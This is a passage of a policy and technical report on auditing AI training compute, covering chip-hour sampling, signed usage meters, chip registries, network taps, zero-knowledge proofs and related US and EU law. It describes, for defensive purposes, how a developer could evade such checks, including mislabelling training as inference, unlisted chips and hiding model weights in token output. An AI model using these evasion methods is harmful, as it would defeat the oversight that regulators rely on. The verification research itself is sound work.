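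If a share *s* of the hours is false, and a check that lands on a false hour detects it with probability *d*, then the probability that *n* checks all miss is (1 − *s* × *d*)^*n*. The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Case | False share of the inference hours | Samples for a chance of missing below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 54% | 6 |
| Each check recognises only half of the false hours | 54% | 15 |
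| Hidden training ran at 60% utilisation | 31% | 13 |
| Hidden training ran at 60% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic | 16% | 28 |
| The developer declared 9.5×10^25 for the same 48 million hours | 4.2% | 108 |
| The developer declared 9.9×10^25 for the same 48 million hours | 0.8% | 568 |

The utilisation problem disappears if the meters count operations. The auditor can then sample hours with probability proportional to their signed counts. Hidden training that ran faster would take fewer hours, but the auditor would be just as likely to find it. If the signed total for all the inference were less than 4×10^25 operations, the auditor would not need a sample.

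That remedy isn't available for a declaration close to the threshold, because a small lie is enough to cross it. Still, 568 checks out of 60 million hours is manageable if each check takes few resources.

The auditor also needs to check the idle hours. Signed counts make this easy, since an idle chip's total barely increases. Without them, the auditor would have to draw samples from all 72 million hours outside the declared training, and would need eight samples instead of six.

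The auditor must sample chip-hours independently. Thousands of chips work on the same training job at once, so six chips from one job in the same hour give the auditor little more information than one chip would. The developer must also submit its labels before the auditor draws the sample. Otherwise it could relabel the hours it knew the auditor would examine.

Checks that sometimes raise false alarms need a larger sample. Suppose the auditor uses a telemetry classifier that catches 43% of disguised training and wrongly flags 3% of honest work, like the worst case in Rahman and Tajdari's tests. With 15 samples, an honest developer would have a 37% chance of at least one false flag. With 100 samples, the auditor should expect about 3 flags from an honest developer and about 25 from one that had mislabelled 54% of its inference. With a limit of ten flags, the auditor would misjudge either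 developer in fewer than one in a thousand audits. These figures assume that the classifier's errors are random, but one classifier consistently labelled prompt reading as training.

### Chips that are not on the list

Sampling can check only the hours recorded in the log. If the developer trained the same model on another 13,500 chips at 35% utilisation for the same 100 days, the true total would be just over 10^26. Every signature from the 50,000 listed chips would still be valid, because valid signatures cannot prove that there are no unlisted chips.

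A registry helps by recording chips before they reach the developer. If the manufacturer sold the developer 63,500 chips and only 50,000 appear in the logs, the developer has to explain the other 13,500. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Older chips are harder to trace because many owners bought them before any registry existed.

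To find unlisted chips during a site inspection, inspectors should pick chips from the server racks and look them up in the registry. If they only picked chips from the registry and then located them, they would never find an unlisted one. If the extra 13,500 chips were in the same building, they would make up 21% of the total, and 20 random picks would have a 99% chance of including at least one. But the inspectors need access to every room. Scher and Thiergart say that such inspections could begin immediately, with inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed.

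Electricity records give a rougher check. At about one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, the listed chips would need about 50 MW and the extra ones another 13.5 MW, a 27% increase that would be hard to explain by weather. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

Chips in a different building are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-class chips. Sites of that size need cooling plants that are unusually large for such small buildings. A 1,000-chip site can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, whose classifier found every facility above that size and missed all four below it.

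A single site holding the extra 13,500 chips would be large enough to detect, but the developer could spread them over 14 sites of fewer than 1,000 each if low-communication training worked at that scale. Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders could not rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the developer also hid its sites. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers should concentrate on tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because of distributed training.

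### Repeating part of the calculation

An auditor can check declared training by repeating part of it. Baker and colleagues describe picking two adjacent checkpoints at random, rerunning the training between them and comparing the result with the later checkpoint. For inference, the auditor regenerates a random sample of answers.

The amount of computation needed to repeat the training between two checkpoints depends on how far apart they are. If the example's cluster completes one training step per second, each step takes about 5.6 chip-hours. At the same efficiency, a cluster of 100 chips that both sides trust could repeat one step in a little over three minutes, but would need more than eight days to repeat a full hour of training. A checkpoint of 500 billion parameters takes about 1 TB at two bytes per parameter, so saving one after every step would fill 8.6 million TB. The developer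 could instead save hourly checkpoints, about 2,400 TB in all, and recreate individual steps when the auditor asks for them.

A matching result doesn't prove that the developer trained the model as declared. For example, the code could overwrite the parameters with values the developer prepared in advance and hid in the data. Baker and colleagues list several defences, including starting from provably random parameters, randomising the data order, and testing whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it saw most recently. They caution that these defences have had only limited testing. A random data order is also impossible in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data as it learns.

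Compute accounting gives developers an incentive to exaggerate the work they declare. A developer with 32 million hours to explain could claim to have run the same inference twice, or submit code with extra calculations that it never performed. The auditor can search for duplicates and ask for intermediate results, but Baker and colleagues expect the extra calculations to be the hardest to detect. A signed operation count doesn't solve this problem, because the developer could attribute the operations from hidden training to the falsely declared inference.

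Repetition also makes power readings more useful. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, power readings alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of a machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work could use faster 8-bit arithmetic. With repetition, they lowered the limit to 5.9%. At the 50,000-chip site, that would be 2.5×10^25 operations, less than the 4×10^25 needed to cross the threshold, so the auditor could support the declaration without meters in the chips. However, the measurements come from A100 chips tested one at a time, and applying them to a large site of H100s is a big extrapolation.

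### Network taps that store committed evidence

The gateway design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would tap every link between a data center and the outside world and send the auditor only hashes of the traffic. The developer would keep the original data in case the auditor asks for some of it. Passive optical splitters, which copy a light signal without electronics, would let the developer confirm that only hashes reach the auditor.

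The sampling arithmetic is the same as for chip-hours. If 0.1% of the records were false, a check of 3,200 random requests would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, no matter how much traffic the site handled.

The taps could test the inference label, though they would not count operations. The design's most demanding case assumes that each chip produces 2,000 tokens per second, with about 200 bytes of traffic per token. At that rate, 32 million hours of real inference would send out about 46 PB. If most of that traffic were missing, the auditor would have reason to ask what the chips had been doing. The explanation might be innocent, since a company's own research might use inference whose output never leaves the building.

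A developer could also smuggle out the results of hidden work. Repeated calculations don't always match exactly, so the developer could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. The site's declared inference would occupy 25,000 chips on average, so its tokens could carry about 5 megabits of hidden data per second, enough to send out a 1 TB model in about 19 days. The designers call this the main remaining weakness and hope that more repeatable inference will fix it.

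The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. So far, the proposal consists of a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second. Taps on the links between the accelerators would give more direct evidence of training, but the designers have left those for later work.

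### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation gave a stated result without revealing the data that went into it. A developer could use one to prove its training-compute total while keeping the model secret.

Existing systems are far too slow for this. One takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters, and Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose proving only random samples of the work:

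1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, starting parameters and data, along with a maximum number of operations.
2. During training, the chips hash their intermediate results at every step, and a tap or network card hashes the traffic between servers.
3. The auditor chooses a step and some random values from it.
4. The developer repeats the step and proves that those values match the earlier hashes and follow from the declared calculation.

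Each proof also includes a running total of operations. The proof adds the step's operations to the previous total and fails if the result exceeds the declared maximum. With a maximum of 10^26 operations, the regulator could confirm that the run stayed below the threshold without learning the model's design.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips' arithmetic exactly repeatable, which slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. They expect a deployable proof of concept in about three years, compared with six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips.

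That schedule looks optimistic. The paper lists 13 open problems, and nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with even a million parameters. If that proved impossible, the method would need a redesign. The method also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training at several sites.

The running total covers only the declared run. If the developer trained a second model on other chips, or secretly continued the first one there, the proofs for the declared run would still pass, so the auditor still needs the list of chips and the sample of inference hours.

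| Evidence | What it could confirm | Reported cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating sampled work | That declared work gives the declared results | A trusted cluster | Limited experiments |
| Power sensors with repetition | Total operations, to within 5.9% of capacity at best | No estimate | Tests on single A100s |
| Network taps at the site boundary | What entered and left the site | A few engineers for a few months, for a demonstration | Design and simulation |
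| Zero-knowledge proofs | That the declared run followed its design and stayed under a limit | 2% to 10% of training cost | Design; key proof not yet demonstrated |

None of these would replace a meter today. Repetition is the most useful addition, because it can check the labels that a meter takes from the host.

### Signs of error or tampering

Most irregularities in a log will have dull explanations, especially at a site where hardware fails 24 times a day.

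| Sign | What it could mean | Innocent cause | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in the sequence numbers | Withheld records | Network or storage failure | The chip's next lifetime total |
| Chip silent at the end | The developer moved or hid it | Hardware failure | Seeing the broken chip |
| Invalid signature | Edited record | Data corrupted in transfer | A fresh copy of the record |
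| Unknown firmware fingerprint | Altered firmware | Update missing from the auditor's list | The manufacturer's list of versions |
| Lifetime total goes down | Restored old memory | Faulty memory | Inspecting the chip |
| Repeated restarts just before a save | Attempt to lose operations | Faulty power supply | Comparison with neighbouring servers |
| Two chips with one identity | Copied key | Software bug that duplicates serial numbers | Inspecting both chips |
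| High operation count in idle hours | Hidden work | Hardware tests | Test records |
| Repeated calculation doesn't match | False declaration | Rounding differences or a faulty chip | Repeating it on other hardware |
| More electricity than the chips need | Unlisted chips | Inefficient cooling | Inspecting the site |

An auditor can leave irregularities unresolved if the total stays below the threshold even when all the unexplained hours are counted as training at the H100's full 8-bit speed. With a declaration of 6×10^25, up to 5.6 million chip-hours could remain unexplained. With a declaration of 9.5×10^25, the limit would be about 700,000 chip-hours, and 300 chips that logged nothing for the whole 100 days would exceed it.

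## What it would take to introduce metering

The auditor's procedure works best when chips sign a count of their operations, but no accelerator on sale does that. Where the meter goes would determine how long it takes to add and who has to agree to it.

### Four routes and who has to cooperate

Metering software on the host would be among the quickest options to introduce, since a cloud provider or an outside company could write it without changing the accelerator. It would still rely on the protected modes that processor makers supply. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA's early version of its protected mode covered only one server at a time in April 2025, while the example run uses 2,500 eight-chip servers.

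New firmware could add metering to chips already in data centers, but only if the manufacturer signs it. Petrie and Aarne point out that several companies make the parts on an accelerator board. The maker of the network chip, for example, might add a meter without help from the accelerator's designer. New firmware would still be exposed to the old hardware's weaknesses. An attacker with physical access to the chip can disturb its voltage just as it checks the signature, and a chip without defenses against this may then accept unsigned firmware.

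Operators could also add parts to existing servers. Some servers have spare slots, and Amazon already replaces NVIDIA's network card with its own in one of NVIDIA's rack systems. Another candidate is the server's management module, which is easy to swap and already has power readings. But the training data doesn't pass through it, so Petrie and Aarne expect its readings to be easier to fake. A server could also leave the supply chain before anyone fits the part.

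Building the meter into new chips avoids that last problem because the factory prints it on every chip.

| Route | Who has to act | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host software | Cloud provider or developer, using processor makers' protected modes | Among the quickest | Operator can use hosts without it |
| Signed firmware | Chip designer, or the maker of another part on the board | Among the quickest, once the maker agrees | Depends on the old chip's defences |
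| Added parts | Data-center operator and a parts maker | Shorter than for new chips | Easier to remove or bypass |
| New chips | Accelerator designer | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Unmetered chips stay in use |

### How long new chips would take

Petrie and Aarne get their estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years by adding two periods. They guess that putting the hardware into all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Data from Epoch AI suggest that after a new generation launches, the old one remains useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The design period is less certain. NVIDIA doesn't publish its schedules, but some sources say a major change takes three years, which would narrow the total to between 5.7 and 6.9 years.

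Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. Onni Aarne worked on both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Either period starts only when a manufacturer begins active work, and no manufacturer has announced that it has begun. Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build by 2030. Built-in hardware will almost certainly miss the 2027 target. If a manufacturer started in January 2027, the estimated period would end between September 2030 and the end of 2034. NVIDIA has begun selling its next generation, Vera Rubin, without announcing a signed usage meter for it.

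Even this estimate may be too short if the legal threshold is fixed. It measures when old chips stop being useful at the frontier, but 20,000 H100s will be able to reach 10^26 operations for as long as they work. A company training a model well behind the frontier could therefore cross the threshold on unmetered chips.

But a regulator doesn't need a meter on every chip. It could assume that any of the 20,000 chips without a meter ran at their 16-bit peak throughout. If the metered chips show the declared average of 35%, the total then stays below 10^26 as long as no more than about 7,200 chips, or 36%, are unmetered. If the regulator assumes 8-bit arithmetic, the limit on unmetered chips falls to about 2,800. Metering could therefore become useful well before the last old chip is retired.

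### How ready the technology is

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". On-chip metering is on the third step, "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari based the ratings on published work rather than tests, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
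| Cloud providers' usage records | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Workload classification | Currently deployable with cooperative providers; near-term against evasion |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Customer identity checks | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D |
| Protected environments that attest to training | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor | Requires R&D |

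A single rating for all on-chip metering hides large differences. The H100 already has operation counters, and Intel has sold processors with a signed usage meter, but nobody has demonstrated an accelerator that counts operations, signs the count and resists tampering by its owner. Building one looks more like hard engineering than uncertain research, though the work on tamper resistance could still fail.

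Designers of international agreements haven't settled on chip-based methods. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven would use on-site inspectors and four would use on-chip verification.

No chip maker has publicly committed to a usage meter. NVIDIA's promises of 30 November 2026, including the Fleet Intelligence requirement, cover the location and identity of chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

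The dispute over location tracking suggests how chip makers might respond to a metering rule. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called a bill's proposed tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays a later account from Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, who said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that of course they could do it. NVIDIA did not confirm this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that working prototypes of location checks exist on H100s. It also objects that trade associations want proof at global scale before any rule, although only a rule is likely to produce deployment at that scale. The same argument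 would apply to meters, but the prototypes would not help with metering because they time signals and don't count arithmetic.

### What the US Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, a bill meant to stop the smuggling of advanced chips, was introduced in May 2025. By November 2026 it was in the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval it needed from leaders to join the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass it, though it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

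The best public guide to the bill's details is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version Huizenga offered to the House in June. Eastland's sources say the bill changed little in the final talks. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow a reliable check on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country such as China. Acceptable mechanisms include on-site inventories, statements by a trusted company that it still controls all its chips, and timed signals between the chip and a server at a known location.

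None of these mechanisms records how much work a chip does. The text also says that it does not direct the department to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States, demand a kill switch, or mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. A signed log could show that a chip is where it should be, but an inventory would show this just as well.

A later stage of the bill leaves slightly more room for metering. Two years after enactment, and then annually for three more years, the department would assess "enhanced" mechanisms, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. It could then require them for exports. A usage meter might qualify as a way to enforce the new limits on remote access, but that reading is a stretch, and the purpose would still be export control. The deadlines for this stage add up to about four years, as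 Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the June text gives the same dates. If the bill became law in December 2026, enhanced mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

The most useful part of the bill for compute accounting is probably a power to keep a record of each exported chip's location and end user. An auditor needs such a list to find chips that never report. However, keeping the record is optional, and it would leave out chips in the United States.

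Foster plans a stronger bill for 2027. It would require licences to run advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Chips that check licences need protected keys and firmware, which a meter needs too. If a licence allowed a set number of operations, the chip would also have to count them.

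### Audits in Illinois and measurement rules in Europe

Illinois's SB 315 instead provides for independent audits from 2028. An auditor could accept signed logs as evidence, and might well prefer them to a spreadsheet. But an audit requirement alone would not oblige a developer to install a meter, so the developer could offer its ordinary records. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add audits of AI systems that help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That requirement alone would not oblige developers to install meters either.

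The European Commission has the strongest powers of the three. It can already accept hardware-based estimates of training compute, and a signed log would improve on these. The AI Act also lets it ask providers for information it needs to assess compliance. That could cover existing logs, but providers can't supply logs that their chips didn't record.

The Commission could turn to Article 53(5) of the Act to require new records. That article lets it adopt detailed rules on how providers measure and calculate the figures in their technical documentation, including training compute, so that the documentation is comparable and verifiable. Nobody has tested whether such rules could require hardware-signed readings. A provider would reasonably object if it couldn't buy chips that produce them, and the Commission's current guidelines let providers estimate compute from the model's design instead.

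| Law | Could it accept signed logs? | Could it require them? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Yes, as evidence against diversion | Only through later rules for exported chips, and doubtfully |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, as audit evidence | Not through the audit duty alone |
| EU AI Act | Yes, as a hardware-based estimate | Possibly, through rules on measurement |

### Backdoors and surveillance

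People who distrust government functions in chips often cite the Clipper chip. The US government proposed it in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls, with agencies holding copies of the keys so that investigators could listen in. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could bypass the key-sharing and still have the encryption. The government abandoned the scheme within a few years.

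The United States and China now have the same suspicion of each other. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any, and its chief security officer, David Reber, cited the Clipper chip as a warning against building such controls into hardware.

Unlike the Clipper chip's keys, a usage meter's private key signs totals and decrypts nothing, so a thief who copied it could forge logs but could not read a customer's data. A meter also doesn't need to accept outside commands, apart from a verifier's request for a fresh record. This is a good reason to keep meters separate from licences and off-switches. Ansari observes that the main objection to remote disabling is political, because whoever holds the switch gains leverage over other countries. A bill like Foster's would combine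 metering with these controls.

Updates remain a worry because a manufacturer that can change a meter's firmware could add functions nobody agreed to. Petrie and Aarne would let their guarantee processor accept an update only if enough parties named in advance approve it. They also suggest comparing the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Their other option is to install processors from three manufacturers and act on the majority's answer, though they concede that extra suppliers may give a saboteur another way in. These measures suit a separate processor much better than a meter built into proprietary firmware, so the firmware meter, which is the cheapest option, is also the one a foreign government has most reason to distrust.

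### Military secrecy

A defence ministry would not want a foreign inspector, or perhaps even a civilian regulator at home, to know how many accelerators it has and when they are busy. Petrie and Aarne start from the related problem that the parties to an international agreement may not all trust any one body with a close view of their AI programs. Their solution resembles the one for trade secrets in that it discloses only a signed statement of compliance.

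Domestic laws can exempt military work, as the EU's AI Act does for systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. But an exemption creates a loophole. If the developer in the example said that 5,000 of its chips were doing secret government work, the auditor could not sample those chips' hours, so the ministry would have to confirm the number of chip-hours without saying what they were for.

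### Cost and performance

O'Gara and colleagues list cost, disruption to operations and lead time among the open problems for every hardware mechanism they discuss. The public cost of related schemes looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates federal spending under the House committee's version at about $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Companies would bear the rest, and a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, mentions new compliance costs for NVIDIA.

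Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a meter costing 1% to 2% of the chip's price. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be $6 million to $12 million for the 20,000 chips. A loss of speed could matter more. If metering slowed training by 3%, the 100-day run would take about three days longer, and every customer's work would slow down, including that of customers far below any threshold. Metering would affect only a small share of all chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

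### Whether compute is still worth measuring

Some critics think the meter would measure the wrong thing. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that current compute thresholds are short-sighted and likely to fail, partly because the relation between compute and risk keeps changing. Ansari reports that developers can get a more capable model without crossing a threshold by fine-tuning an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger one, enlarging a model after its initial training, or spending more compute when the model answers questions.

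This objection is stronger because meters would arrive slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. After 3.7 years, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 7.7×10^24, which 2,600 chips could do in 100 days at the example's average rate. After 7.9 years it would take about 4×10^23, which 140 chips could do in the same time. Even if the meters worked perfectly, they could show almost every dangerous run to be far below the limit.

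A regulator could lower the threshold, and metering would still work better than some other tools. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitoring known chips stays workable as the compute needed falls, because each chip has its own monitoring, whereas finding hidden sites becomes intractable. A lower threshold would cover many more companies, though. Meters also record the compute used to answer questions, which current thresholds ignore, so a law could start counting it without new hardware. They do not address capabilities that come from better algorithms. The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on compute alone, but a weaker reason to leave the compute figure unchecked while laws depend on it.

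### A first trial with present equipment

A cloud provider and a willing developer could test much of the system now. They might use 64 servers with 512 Blackwell GPUs for 30 days, or about 369,000 chip-hours. At the example's average rate per chip, the GPUs would perform 4.6×10^23 operations, enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. The model should be open so that anyone could calculate the expected number of operations from its published size and training data.

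The developer would rent virtual machines, which leaves the provider in control of the hosts. The provider would collect tensor-core activity, number format and energy use, total them by hour and sign each record with a key in the host's security module. Fleet Intelligence could supply the daily firmware check. The log would take up only about 110 MB. At the failure rate used earlier, the auditor should see about seven real hardware failures, enough to test the rules for silent chips.

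A separate team should then try to cheat without telling the auditor when. It could withhold records, restart servers just before a save, label training as inference, replace the monitoring program and move some work to servers the log doesn't cover. The trial would measure how many of these attempts the auditor caught, how many legitimate events raised an alarm, how much collecting the records slowed training and how many staff hours the audit took.

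The provider's signature would not protect the logs from the provider or from anyone else who could tamper with the machines, so the trial could test the accounting but not whether the meter was secure. It could still show whether activity readings convert to operations within the Commission's 30% margin, which matters for European filings. The team could calibrate the readings by running the chips' detailed operation counters for a few minutes on a sample of servers. If the readings were still 40% too high for a model of known size, a provider could not safely use them for its declaration, signed or not.
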